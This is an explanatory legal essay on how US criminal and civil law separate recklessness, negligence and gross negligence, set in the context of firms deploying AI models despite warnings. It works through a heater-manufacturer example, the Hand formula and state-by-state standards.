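# Recklessness and negligence when firms deploy AI systems despite warnings

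## What separates recklessness from negligence?

Recklessness and negligence are two kinds of legal fault for unintended harm. A reckless person knows of a serious, unjustified risk and takes it anyway. A negligent person fails to take reasonable care, typically by not noticing a risk that a sensible person would have noticed. American courts have long made this distinction in manslaughter prosecutions and in suits over cars, drugs and machinery. It now also matters for companies that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) models, whether they release them to customers or use them internally. If a firm deploys a model despite bad test results and objections from its engineers, and somebody is harmed, its legal position depends a good deal on what the people in charge knew.

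In law, a person's mental state, or mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"), is what the person intended, knew or failed to notice when acting. For centuries judges and legislators named mental states crime by crime, with words such as "maliciously", "wantonly" and "feloniously" that had no settled meaning. *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), a survey for the Congressional Research Service, reports that a national commission once counted 78 terms for mental states in the main criminal title of the federal statutes. Most lawyers now use the vocabulary of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985). The Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, adopted the Code in 1962 as a template for legislatures, so it has no force until a state enacts it. Herbert Wechsler, its chief drafter, counted thirty-four state codes it had influenced by 1983, some far more than others.

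### The four mental states

The Code has four mental states, from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A person causes a result purposely when causing it is their "conscious object", and knowingly when they are aware that it is "practically certain" to follow from what they do. Recklessness and negligence, by contrast, concern risks.

Suppose a firm sells an electric heater with a wiring fault, the heater catches fire, and the customer dies. A single owner makes every decision, so there is no question about whose state of mind counts as the firm's. These facts stay the same from case to case, and only the owner's state of mind changes.

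- **Purpose.** The owner wants this customer dead and sells him the heater for that reason.
- **Knowledge.** The owner bears the customer no ill will. But every heater in the batch has burst into flames within an hour of use, and he knows that this customer will run his overnight in a locked room from which he cannot escape. He wants the stock gone and sells it.
- **Recklessness.** An engineer has reported that about one heater in two thousand will start a fire, and that a cheap cut-off switch would prevent it. The owner understands the report, hopes for the best and ships the heater without the switch.
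- **Negligence.** No report exists, because the owner never ran the overheating test that any competent manufacturer runs. He sincerely believes that the heater is safe.

If no sensible test could have revealed the defect, the owner would not even have been negligent, and the death would be an accident for which the owner was not to blame.

Justice Elena Kagan's plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021) sorts the four levels of fault into two pairs. It groups purpose with knowledge because in both the person makes a deliberate choice with full awareness of the coming harm, and recklessness with negligence because both involve "insufficient concern with a risk of injury". The difference between recklessness and negligence can still decide a case, as it did in the Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Colorado had prosecuted a man for making threats and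 had shown only that a reasonable person would have taken his statements as threatening. The Court vacated the judgment because the First Amendment required the state to prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker was aware that others could take his words as threats of violence and delivered them anyway. Kagan wrote for the majority that reckless defendants are guilty of more than "a bad mistake", because they knew that they might badly hurt someone and chose to take that chance.

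### The two definitions, element by element

The Code defines recklessness and negligence in adjacent paragraphs, section 2.02(2)(c) and (d), and its drafters deliberately made the definitions parallel.

| Element | Recklessness, §2.02(2)(c) | Negligence, §2.02(2)(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The person "consciously disregards" the risk | The person "should be aware" of the risk |
| Quality of the risk | "Substantial and unjustifiable" | The same |
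| What the risk is a risk of | That a material element of the offense exists or will result from the conduct | The same |
| What the jury considers | The nature and degree of the risk, the nature and purpose of the conduct, and the circumstances known to the person | The same |
| What must be a "gross deviation" | Disregarding the risk | Failing to perceive it |
| Yardstick | The conduct of a law-abiding person in the same situation | The care of a reasonable person in the same situation |

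Under the Code, recklessness and negligence require the same degree of risk, and only awareness of that risk separates them. The owner who skipped the test and the owner who read the report exposed the customer to the same danger. Neither is criminally at fault unless the danger was substantial, unjustifiable and a gross departure from what one may expect of people. How large and how unjustified the risk must be is disputed, but the dispute is the same for both. The standards in the last row are worded differently, though the difference seems to matter little. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains that state's version of the Code, measures both kinds of defendant against a law-abiding person.

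A "material element" is, roughly, a part of the crime's definition that concerns the harm the law is trying to prevent. In homicide the central one is the death. To be reckless, a person must therefore be aware of the relevant risk. Under section 2.03(3) of the Code, a person has not recklessly caused a result outside the risk he was aware of, with two exceptions. The first is where the actual harm was of the same kind as the one he foresaw and not too remote. The second is where it differed only in its victim or in being less serious. An owner who has been warned about a sharp edge on the heater's casing, but does not know the heater could catch fire, is not reckless about a fatal fire if he sells it.

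Even in negligence, as the fourth row shows, the jury looks at "the circumstances known to him". Suppose that three customers have returned heaters with scorched casings, and the owner has put them in a cupboard without drawing any conclusion. He knows the facts but has missed the risk. His failure to perceive it looks much worse than that of an owner with no returns, but it is still negligence. A jury may not believe that he missed the risk, however, because the scorched heaters are also evidence that he saw the danger, and if he did, he was reckless. Much the same evidence can therefore support either verdict, depending on what the jury infers about his state of mind.

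A written warning on the owner's desk is evidence that he was aware of the risk, but it does not prove it. He may never have opened the warning, or he may have read it, looked into the matter and honestly concluded that the engineer was wrong. If that conclusion was foolish, he may well be negligent, but it is harder to say that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk.

Negligence, by contrast, does not depend on what the defendant believed about the danger, so the defendant's personal limitations are mostly irrelevant. The Hawaii commentary, following the Code's drafters, lets a jury consider blindness or a blow to the head as part of the person's "situation", but not heredity, intelligence or temperament, because considering those would leave no objective standard.

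Scholars have long disagreed about whether the criminal law should punish inadvertence. Critics, including the Cambridge scholar Glanville Williams, have argued that negligence belongs to civil law. Their case is intuitive, since a person who never saw the risk never chose to impose it. The drafters replied, in reasoning the Hawaii State Legislature adopted, that the threat of punishment gives people "an additional motive to take care before acting" and to think about what might go wrong. This argument seems stronger for a manufacturer than for a distracted individual, because a manufacturer can decide in advance how much testing to pay for. Still, the drafters agreed with the critics that negligence should not generally be enough for a crime, and thought that courts should often sentence it differently.

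### What a prosecutor must prove

Many criminal statutes forbid an act without naming a mental state. Under section 2.02(3) of the Model Penal Code, the prosecution must then prove purpose, knowledge or recklessness. Negligence is not enough, so a legislature that wants to punish people for risks they failed to notice must say so in the statute. Under section 2.02(5), proof of a more culpable mental state also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one. A prosecutor who shows that the heater's owner read and understood the engineer's report has therefore also met the requirement for negligence.

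Federal criminal law has never adopted this scheme. As Foster explains, it contains no general definitions of mental states, and when a federal statute doesn't specify one, courts ordinarily presume that Congress meant to require a guilty mind, typically at least knowledge of the facts that make the conduct wrongful. But Congress has expressly made some negligent violations of water-pollution limits a crime, and courts require no mental state at all for a class of "public welfare" offenses, most of them regulatory.

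The American Law Institute's Code grades homicide by the defendant's state of mind. A purposeful or knowing killing is murder, a felony of the first degree. A reckless killing is manslaughter, a felony of the second degree, although it rises to murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". A negligent killing is negligent homicide, a felony of the third degree. The owner who ignored the report therefore faces a manslaughter charge, while the owner who skipped the test faces a charge of negligent homicide, even though each caused one death by fire.

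The gap is even wider when nobody gets hurt. Under section 211.2, a person commits the misdemeanor of reckless endangerment if he recklessly does something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". No injury is required, so the owner who understood the report and shipped the heater may have committed this offense even if the customer uses the heater for ten winters without incident. There is no matching general offense for the owner who never knew, so whether he committed a crime depends on whether the heater burns.

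### Ordinary negligence in civil law

Most disputes over dangerous products never reach a prosecutor. Instead, the injured person sues, usually for ordinary negligence. This claim has four parts: a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, harm to the plaintiff, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the jury decides whether the defendant was negligent, whether the plaintiff was harmed, and whether the negligence was "a substantial factor" in causing the harm. The judge decides whether a duty existed, because that is a question of law. Most of the argument is about breach. Under the Council's companion instruction, *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), jurors decide whether the defendant did something that a reasonably careful person would not have done in the same situation,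 or failed to do something that such a person would have done.

The best-known attempt to define "reasonably careful" more exactly comes from Judge Learned Hand, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, a tug's crew was rearranging barges in New York Harbor and let six of them break loose. One, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier without a good excuse. The court had to decide whether his employer, the barge's owner, was partly to blame for the sinking.

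Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the gravity *L* of the injury if she did, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Failing to take the precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*

that is, when the precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent, discounted by how unlikely the harm is. In a crowded wartime harbor, with crews shifting barges in haste through the short January days, Hand thought it fair to require an attendant on board during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand did not pretend to have measured anything. He offered the algebra as a way to bring the idea "into relief", and he added that the barge must not become the attendant's prison.

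Suppose a heater fire causes $600,000 of harm on average, one heater in 2,000 starts a fire, and the cut-off switch costs $5. The expected harm per heater is $600,000 ÷ 2,000, or $300, so leaving out the switch is plainly negligent. If only one heater in 300,000 caught fire, the expected harm would be $2, and leaving out the switch would not be negligent under the formula. Such numbers are seldom available in real cases. The American Law Institute's later restatement of tort law, reprinted in *Breach of Duty*, a chapter of an open casebook on H2O, keeps the same three considerations as "primary factors" but leaves the jury to weigh them without arithmetic. It also specifies that the likelihood and severity of harm must be foreseeable, so a defendant is not held responsible for dangers that nobody could have anticipated.

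The formula does not include the defendant's awareness of the danger. An owner who had no idea of the danger can be liable, and so can one who knew of it and skimped on the switch. Civil negligence therefore covers both noticed and unnoticed risks, and a plaintiff need not prove whether the defendant knew of the risk.

Civil negligence also requires less fault than criminal negligence. If the chance of fire is one in 100,000, the expected harm is $6 and the switch costs $5, so the owner is negligent under Hand's test by a dollar. Nobody would call that a gross deviation from the care of a reasonable person, which the Code requires before it treats inadvertence as a crime. California's civil instructions have no such requirement, so a modest lapse is enough. Some states distinguish the two standards less sharply. When Hawaii enacted its code, the legislature added a lesser form of negligent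 homicide based on "simple negligence", which its commentary describes as essentially the civil standard. Civil law also has its own category for extreme carelessness, gross negligence, which states define differently.

### What turns on the label

A firm that hurts someone through ordinary negligence usually has to pay compensation, but a finding of recklessness can have more serious consequences. Under the default rule, recklessness is generally enough for criminal liability. In many states it can also support punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant and are not normally justified by ordinary negligence. A customer's signed waiver may defeat a claim for ordinary negligence, but courts are much less willing to enforce one against a claim of recklessness. Some civil claims require at least recklessness. For example, a public figure who sues for defamation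 must show at least reckless disregard of the truth, a rule the U.S. Supreme Court relied on when it chose recklessness as the standard in *Counterman*.

The standard of proof also varies. In an ordinary civil claim, the plaintiff must show only that a fact is "more likely to be true than not true", in the words of the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 200. Obligation to Prove*. In a prosecution, the state must prove every element, including the mental state, beyond a reasonable doubt. Many states require an intermediate standard, clear and convincing evidence, for punitive damages. The Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, describes this as evidence that leaves jurors with a firm belief that the fact is "highly probable".

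Suppose the jurors think it only somewhat more likely than not that the heater's owner read the engineer's report. In a civil suit, they may find that he knew of the danger. But they could not award punitive damages on that basis in a state that requires clear and convincing evidence, and they would have to acquit him on a manslaughter charge. A plaintiff claiming ordinary negligence does not have to prove that the owner read the report.

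## How large and how unjustified must the risk be?

People who drive to work or build bridges knowingly expose others to some chance of death, and the law does not treat them as criminals. The heater's owner is therefore not reckless just because he read and understood the engineer's report. The risk must also be substantial and unjustifiable, and running it must be a gross deviation from lawful conduct. The Model Penal Code does not set a number for any of these requirements.

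### The surgeon

The usual example of a justified risk comes from a 1955 commentary by the Code's Reporter, or chief drafter. In a passage that the Hawaii State Legislature later reproduced, he described a surgeon who knows that an operation will very probably kill the patient but "reasonably thinks the patient has no other, safer chance". In the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Hall* (2000), Justice Bender gave a version in which the operation has a 75 percent chance of killing a patient who will certainly die without it. The surgeon knowingly takes a very large risk but is not reckless, because the operation is the patient's only chance of survival.

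Small changes to the facts remove the justification for operating. Suppose that the patient could have lived comfortably for years without surgery, or that a drug would have cured him at a tenth of the risk. The operation is as dangerous as before, but a surgeon who knows this and operates anyway looks reckless. The justification also depends on the purpose of taking the risk. Robinson (2003) observes in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* that the dangers of dynamiting may be acceptable when the aim is to build a hospital and unacceptable when it is to entertain an explosives club.

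An available precaution changes which benefits can justify the risk. The heater's owner can truthfully say that his heaters keep poor families warm, but they would keep those families just as warm with the cut-off switch, so the warmth cannot justify leaving it out. Omitting the switch saves him only $5 a heater, and he must weigh that saving against the fires.

The precautions a person takes count in their favor, sometimes decisively. Simons, in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?* (2003), cites a 1999 case in which employers had consulted city officials and warned workers away from a dangerous pressurized water pipe. New York's highest court held that they were not guilty of reckless endangerment, because they had tried to avert the risk and so had not disregarded it. Simons finds a similar argument in David Treiman's *Recklessness and the Model Penal Code* (1981).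 It is less clear that precautions help someone who knows that the remaining danger is substantial.

Jurors would weigh a firm's claimed benefits in the same way, by asking what the public gained from having the product now instead of a safer version later. Keeping pace with a rival mainly benefits the firm, so it should carry little weight against a risk to strangers' lives unless the firm can show that falling behind would have left other people worse off.

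### Does "substantial" mean probable?

On April 20, 1997, Nathan Hall, a lift operator at Vail, finished his shift and skied toward the base of the mountain. Witnesses saw him going very fast straight down a bumpy slope, with his weight back and his arms out for balance. He flew off a knoll, saw people below him and could not stop. He hit Allen Cobb, who was crossing the slope. The collision fractured Cobb's skull and killed him.

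Colorado charged Hall with reckless manslaughter, and two lower courts threw the charge out before trial. One of them reasoned that a risk of death is substantial only if death is "at least more likely than not", and skiing too fast plainly doesn't make death that likely. A detective with eleven years' experience in the county knew of only two other fatal collisions on the mountain.

The Colorado Supreme Court reversed, holding that whether a risk is substantial depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A small chance of death can therefore be a substantial risk. If someone loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger, the chance of death is at most one in six, but anyone would call that risk substantial. A high chance of a very minor harm probably is not a substantial risk.

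The court also objected that the lower courts had described Hall's conduct too vaguely. The risk to assess is the one created by the particular conduct, including its faults. "Skiing too fast for the conditions" sounds fairly safe, as does "installing a heater", but the court pointed to a Connecticut case in which an installer created a substantial risk of a deadly fire by wiring a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit and leaving out a lock nut.

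Hall was then tried and convicted of criminally negligent homicide and sentenced to 90 days in jail, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*. That offense requires as large a risk as recklessness does, so the verdict implies that a risk far below fifty percent was large enough.

*Hall* did not settle how small a "substantial" risk can be. Simons suggests, using illustrative figures, that the word might set a fixed minimum probability, such as 5 percent, whatever the harm and however bad the reason for running the risk. Or the minimum might vary, so that a 1 percent chance of death would be enough but a nonfatal injury would require a 10 percent chance. Robinson, like the Colorado court, favors a sliding scale, on which a less probable harm must be more serious before the criminal law forbids the risk.

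### Two risks with equal expected deaths

Suppose that one plant manager keeps a process running although it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an explosion that would kill all 1,000 people in the town next door. Another manager sends a worker to make a repair that has a 1 in 10 chance of killing him. Both managers know the odds. The expected number of deaths is the same:

1/10,000 × 1,000 = 0.1 (explosion)

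1/10 × 1 = 0.1 (repair)

Whether each risk is substantial depends on what the word means.

| Reading of "substantial" | Explosion: 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths | Repair: 1 in 10 chance of one death |
|---|---|---|
| Death must be more likely than not | Not substantial | Not substantial |
| Fixed minimum of 5 percent | Not substantial | Substantial |
| Minimum that varies with the kind of harm, here 1 percent for any death | Not substantial | Substantial |
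| Probability multiplied by the number of deaths | Same as the repair | Same as the explosion |
| No separate requirement of size | Depends on the manager's reasons | Depends on the manager's reasons |

A fixed minimum probability is hard to defend when many lives are at stake. If the minimum were 5 percent, someone who, for fun, knowingly took a 4 percent risk of killing a thousand people would not be reckless, even though the expected number of deaths is forty. A sliding scale avoids this result only if it counts the number of possible deaths as well as the kind of harm.

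Counting the number of possible deaths seems the better reading of the Code, though not obviously so. Under the Code, jurors must consider the "nature and degree" of the risk, and a danger to a whole town surely differs in nature from a danger to one worker. But manslaughter requires only one death, so the relevant risk might simply be the chance that somebody dies, which is a thousand times smaller for the explosion than for the repair. *Hall* concerned a single death, so the Colorado court did not need to decide the point.

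Even if both risks are substantial, the managers may not be equally to blame. In *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* (2010), Simons compares two drivers speeding to a hospital. One knowingly kills a pedestrian to save five passengers, and the other creates a 20 percent risk of killing a pedestrian to save one passenger. Both save five lives for every expected death, but Simons thinks the knowing killing is much harder to justify. He argues that it matters how a risk is spread and whether people would consent to it. The spread of risk counts against the repair, because one worker bears all the danger, while each resident of the town faces only a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. But the worker may have agreed to the job, and nobody asked the residents to accept their risk.

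For a manufacturer, the answer can also depend on whether the risky act is a single sale or all the sales together. If one heater in 2,000 starts a fire, each sale carries a risk of 0.05 percent, far below any of the minimums in the table. If the owner ships 10,000 heaters, the chance of at least one fire is 1 − (1,999/2,000)^10,000, or more than 99 percent, assuming the fires are independent. It would be odd if he could escape a charge of recklessness because each sale, taken alone, carried a small risk.

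### Does "unjustifiable" do all the work?

Some scholars would drop the requirement that the risk be substantial. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *The Essence of Culpability* (2009), a chapter of their book *Crime and Culpability*, that whether a risk is substantial is not a separate question from whether it is justifiable. On their view, a person is reckless if the risks he believes he is imposing are clearly unjustifiable in light of his reasons. A surgeon can be justified in imposing a very large risk. Alexander imagines the opposite case, in which someone uses a Russian-roulette machine on an unwilling victim, with a minute chance that it will fire. Any fixed minimum would excuse this person if the chance were small enough, even though he has no decent reason to impose any risk.

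In a footnote to their commentary, which Simons quotes, the Code's drafters allowed that a less substantial risk might be enough where there is "no pretense of any justification" for running it.

The best reason for keeping both words is that almost everything people do carries some risk. If the size of the risk never matters by itself, a bad motive can turn an ordinary act into a crime. Alexander and Ferzan accept this. In one of their examples, Frankie drives carefully to the house of someone she plans to murder. They conclude that the driving itself is reckless because it endangers other road users for no worthwhile purpose. Simons replies that even a small benefit, such as dropping a friend at a shop on the way, would probably justify so slight a risk. That may be right, but jurors would still have to weigh the worth of a car journey. Simons also complains that the jury instruction proposed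 in the book gives no guidance about which reasons justify a risk. Requiring the risk to be large would keep cases like Frankie's away from juries.

The word "substantial" also gives the awareness requirement some content. Every driver is aware of some risk. If a defendant had to be aware of nothing more than that, the line between recklessness and negligence would depend almost entirely on what the jury thought of his reasons. Simons has suggested deleting "substantial", but he later offered a compromise that keeps the word and adds that someone with an especially bad reason may not impose even a smaller risk. This covers the roulette machine without asking jurors to examine the motives of careful drivers.

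Whichever approach is right, the risk must outweigh the reasons for taking it by more than a little, because the deviation must be gross. An owner who saves $5 by creating $6 of expected harm to his customers does not meet that standard. If he saves the same $5 by creating $300 of expected harm, sixty times what he saved, a jury could easily find the deviation gross.

No formula determines where the line falls between these cases. The Reporter admitted in 1955 that any statement of the final value judgment would beg the question, and left it to jurors to decide whether the conduct "should be condemned". Robinson objects that this gives people little guidance in advance. Another manufacturer reading about an acquittal cannot tell whether the risk was acceptable, or whether it was unacceptable but the defendant's decision to run it was not quite bad enough to punish.

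### What the person must be aware of

Jurors decide for themselves whether a risk was substantial and unjustifiable. How much of this the defendant must have realized is a separate question. He might have been aware only that there was some risk, or also that it was large, or also that he had no good reason to run it.

The text of the Code does not make clear whether a person must be aware that the risk is unjustifiable. Treiman concluded that the person need only be aware that it is substantial, and Simons agrees. Simons gives the example of a speeding driver who sees a pedestrian and tells his passenger that he can probably avoid the man, and that it is worth the risk anyway. The driver knows the danger is considerable, even if he never thinks of the word "substantial". His belief that the risk is worth it should not help him, since otherwise people could excuse themselves by valuing other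 people's safety too little. Joshua Dressler, another criminal law scholar, disagrees and would require proof that the person realized the risk was very likely unjustifiable.

On Treiman's view, if an executive knows that a product is dangerous, his sincere belief that beating a competitor is worth a few deaths is no defense. An executive who sincerely believes that the danger is tiny is in a much better position. He is aware of a risk, but not of a substantial one, so he does not fit neatly into the usual distinction between noticing a risk and missing it.

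Courts have disagreed about defendants who may have believed their dangerous acts carried little risk. In a New York case from 1975, the defendant claimed that he could stop a person's heartbeat and then stab him without causing harm. He put three knives and a hatchet into a man's chest, and the man died. New York's highest court held that the jury should have had the option of convicting him only of negligent homicide, since he might have failed to perceive the danger. In 1981 a Texas court upheld the reckless manslaughter conviction of a defendant who had drawn a loaded gun in a contest of speed against someone opening a knife. As Simons reads the case, the court seems to have thought it irrelevant whether the defendant believed the risk was minimal.

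A person may also know that he has no idea how large the risk is. Simons, citing Treiman, suggests that this could count as awareness of a substantial risk, at least where the person realizes that the risk might well be substantial. This matters for new products, whose risks can often be estimated only within a wide range. If an owner thinks "this is probably fine, but it could be terrible, and we haven't checked," it is hard to say he believes the risk is small.

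### Opaque recklessness

People often sense that they are doing something dangerous without thinking about what could go wrong. A driver who runs a red light may think it is risky but never explicitly think that she might kill a pedestrian. In *Opaque Recklessness*, Ferzan (2001) argues that the Code's definition does not cover this state of mind.

Ferzan rejects several ways of making it fit. She thinks it misdescribes the driver's thinking to say that the driver chose to risk a death because she chose to risk harm and the harm turned out to be a death. Ferzan also rejects relying on an earlier choice not to consider the danger, because she doubts that people can will themselves to be unconscious of a risk, and that choice might have been just as vague. She rejects theories that punish people for caring too little because those theories do not rest on what the person chose. Ferzan proposes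 a new mental state that combines a conscious decision to do something dangerous with a "preconscious" appreciation of the exact risk, which the driver would recognize if she stopped to think for a second.

In their 2009 book, Alexander and Ferzan treat such a driver as reckless. Simons doubts that their test covers only such cases. He describes a driver who looks away from the road for a couple of seconds to change a CD, perhaps feeling slightly guilty. This driver would also recognize the danger if he thought about it, but he seems merely negligent. There may also be no fact about what the driver at the red light vaguely had in mind. On Alexander and Ferzan's theory, she deserves a severe sentence if it was a dead pedestrian and a light one if it was a dented car.

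Some courts have required only awareness of a fairly general danger. In 1996 the Colorado Supreme Court upheld a reckless child abuse finding against a drunk driver who had not known there were children in the car he hit, because he had disregarded the risk that any car on the road that night might contain children. A Texas court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a woman who was speeding on the wrong side of the road and hit a vehicle hidden by the crest of a hill. Neither driver needed to know about the particular victims. Simons warns that if a general sense of danger is always enough, most negligence becomes recklessness, since nearly everyone knows, for example, that distracted driving can cause a crash.

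The same difficulty arises with a manager who feels uneasy about a product and approves it without asking what might happen. If he senses only that the heater "isn't ready", it is doubtful that he is aware of a risk of death, because he may be thinking of poor reviews. An engineer's report that estimates how many fires there will be makes the danger specific. A manager who has read and understood it can no longer plausibly say that his unease was about reviews.

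## What do civil courts mean by gross negligence and recklessness?

Civil courts have two main labels for fault worse than negligence, "gross negligence" and "recklessness", and the meaning of the first varies by state. In Texas a grossly negligent defendant must have been aware of the danger, while in California extreme carelessness is enough. A plaintiff who wants more than ordinary compensation therefore faces less uniform law than a prosecutor working under the Model Penal Code, which has a single definition of recklessness. Lawyers also use "gross negligence" in criminal cases, where it is sometimes another name for criminal negligence, as the introduction to H2O's *People v. Cabrera* notes.

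Differences between states are easy to miss. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) defines gross negligence in passing as a "failure to use even slight care". A developer could rely on that definition in California, but it omits half of the Texas test.

### Gross negligence in four states

The Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* defines gross negligence in section 41.001(11). The act or omission must have involved "an extreme degree of risk", given the likelihood and severity of the potential harm as seen from the defendant's position at the time. The defendant must also have had "actual, subjective awareness" of that risk and gone ahead with conscious indifference to other people's rights, safety or welfare. Gross negligence is one of three grounds for punitive damages in Texas, along with fraud and malice. Under section 41.003 the plaintiff must prove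 it by clear and convincing evidence, and the jury must be unanimous.

The wording follows the Texas Supreme Court's *Transportation Ins. Co. v. Moriel* (1994). Before that decision, anything worse than simple negligence had counted as gross negligence, according to the Texas House Research Organization (1995). A stack of countertops had fallen on Juan Moriel at work, and his employer's insurer left some of his medical bills unpaid, one for more than two years. A jury gave him $1,000 in actual damages, $100,000 for mental anguish and $1 million in punitive damages. The court held that his evidence of gross negligence was insufficient, but it sent the case back for a new trial because it had made the standard so much clearer.

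The Texas Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Christopher Medina v. Jennifer L. Zuniga* shows how extreme a risk must be for gross negligence. Medina, a high school student, accelerated through his school's parking lot to 24 miles per hour, slowed to about 19 at the exit, looked left but not right, and hit a jogger. He admitted negligence at trial, and the jury also found gross negligence. The court threw out that finding. It called his driving "thoughtless, careless, and risky", but reasoned that if such ordinary failings were enough, punitive damages would be available in the most common kinds of car accident. The court did not consider what Medina knew, because the risk was too small.

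*Medina* describes an extreme risk as "the likelihood of serious injury", as opposed to a remote possibility of injury or a high probability of minor harm. This wording resembles the "more likely than not" test that the Colorado Supreme Court rejected in the skier's case, but the Texas test is probably different, because the statute makes jurors weigh the magnitude of the harm along with its probability. Still, a small chance of a catastrophe fits the Texas language badly. The plant manager who runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing a whole town could quote *Medina* and say that the possibility was remote. His opponents would have to answer that no possibility of a thousand deaths is remote enough to ignore. *Medina*, a parking-lot case, would not squarely support either argument.

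The defendant must have been aware of the risk but need not have foreseen the precise accident or the particular victim, and the jury must judge the risk without hindsight. The defendant must also have been indifferent to the risk. After blackouts during Winter Storm Uri in 2021, thousands of Texans sued the companies that run the state's power lines, in litigation that led to the Texas Supreme Court's *In re Oncor Electric Delivery Co. LLC*. The companies presumably knew that cutting off power in a freeze was dangerous, but they were under orders to reduce the load. Bloomberg Law's *Uri Storm Required Deadly Power Load Shed, Texas Justices Say* (2025) reports that the court found the gross negligence claims inadequate because the customers had alleged nothing to suggest that the companies weren't doing their best, but let the customers try again.

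California's definition of gross negligence, by contrast, concerns how far the conduct fell short and does not refer to what the defendant knew. *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (California Supreme Court, 2007) involved Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with developmental disabilities who drowned at a city summer camp. According to the National Sea Grant Law Center's *City's Liability Waiver Invalid*, she had a seizure while swimming. Her mother had signed a form releasing the city from liability for "any negligent act". The court held that such a release generally cannot cover gross negligence, which it defined as failing to take even minimal care, or as an "extreme departure" from the way people ordinarily behave.

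The notes to California's model jury instruction, in Justia's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained*, distinguish gross negligence from "wanton" or "reckless" misconduct, which is a deliberate act so dangerous that the person knows, or should know, that harm is highly probable. For punitive damages, section 3294 of the state's Civil Code sets a different test, which requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. If the defendant did not intend the injury, malice means despicable conduct carried on with "willful and conscious disregard" of others' rights or safety. A California firm can therefore be grossly negligent and lose the protection of its customers' waivers, yet owe no punitive damages.

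Florida's punitive damages statute, section 768.72, defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to a "conscious disregard or indifference" to the life, safety or rights of the people exposed to it. New York's leading case, *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp.* (1992), concerned a fire in a Manhattan skyscraper and a fire-alarm company whose contract had a clause protecting it from liability. The state's highest court held that no such clause could excuse gross negligence, which it defined as conduct that shows reckless indifference to the rights of others or "smacks" of intentional wrongdoing.

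| State and label | Test | Must the defendant have been aware of the risk? | Main use in the law described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, gross negligence | Extreme degree of risk, and conscious indifference to it | Yes | Punitive damages |
| California, gross negligence | Want of even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct | No | Defeating a waiver |
| California, malice without intent to injure | Despicable conduct with willful and conscious disregard of others' rights or safety | Yes | Punitive damages |
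| Florida, gross negligence | Conduct so reckless or careless that it amounts to conscious disregard or indifference | Probably, though "indifference" leaves room for argument | Punitive damages |
| New York, gross negligence | Reckless indifference to others' rights, or conduct close to intentional wrongdoing | Not expressly | Defeating a contractual limit on liability |

The last column accounts for some of the variation. Where gross negligence leads to punishment, legislatures have tended to require a guilty state of mind. If the only issue is whether a firm can enforce a customer's waiver of the right to sue, extreme carelessness seems to be enough for a court to refuse to enforce it. New York is an exception, since it requires something close to recklessness even to defeat a contract clause.

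Other labels overlap with these. A Texas statute protects emergency-room doctors from suit unless they acted with "willful and wanton negligence". In a 2024 case about delayed antivenom, the Texas Supreme Court held that this phrase means at least gross negligence.

Suppose the heater company's owner put three scorched returns in a cupboard and drew no conclusion from them. If the jury believes he missed the danger, he was not grossly negligent under Texas law. He may well have been under California law, because ignoring three scorched heaters looks like an extreme departure from what manufacturers ordinarily do. But he did not consciously disregard anyone's safety, so he should not owe punitive damages in California either.

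### Recklessness without awareness

On these facts a civil court could also call him reckless, although under the Model Penal Code he would be only negligent. The American Law Institute, which wrote the Code, also publishes the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law that courts often follow but don't have to. Section 500 of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) defines recklessness. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana quotes that section and part of its commentary in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), a ruling on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

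Under section 500, a person is reckless only if he knows, or has reason to know, facts that would lead a reasonable person to realize that the conduct creates an unreasonable risk of physical harm. That risk must be "substantially greater" than the risk that would make the conduct negligent. The commentary describes two kinds of reckless people. One sees a high degree of risk and consciously disregards it. The other has the same facts but "does not realize or appreciate" how great the risk is, although a reasonable person in his position would. In either case, the danger of death or serious injury must be easy to perceive.

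The Code's definition of recklessness does not cover the second kind of person, such as the owner with the scorched heaters, because it requires knowledge of the risk, while Section 500 requires only knowledge of the facts. An owner who skipped the overheating test and had no returns would not fall into this second category, because "reason to know" in the Restatement refers to information a person already has and does not impose a duty to look for more.

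Section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) replaced this definition with a shorter, two-part one. First, the person must either know of the risk or know facts that make it obvious to anyone else in that situation. Second, the precaution that would have reduced the risk must have been so slight a burden relative to the size of the risk that failing to take it shows indifference.

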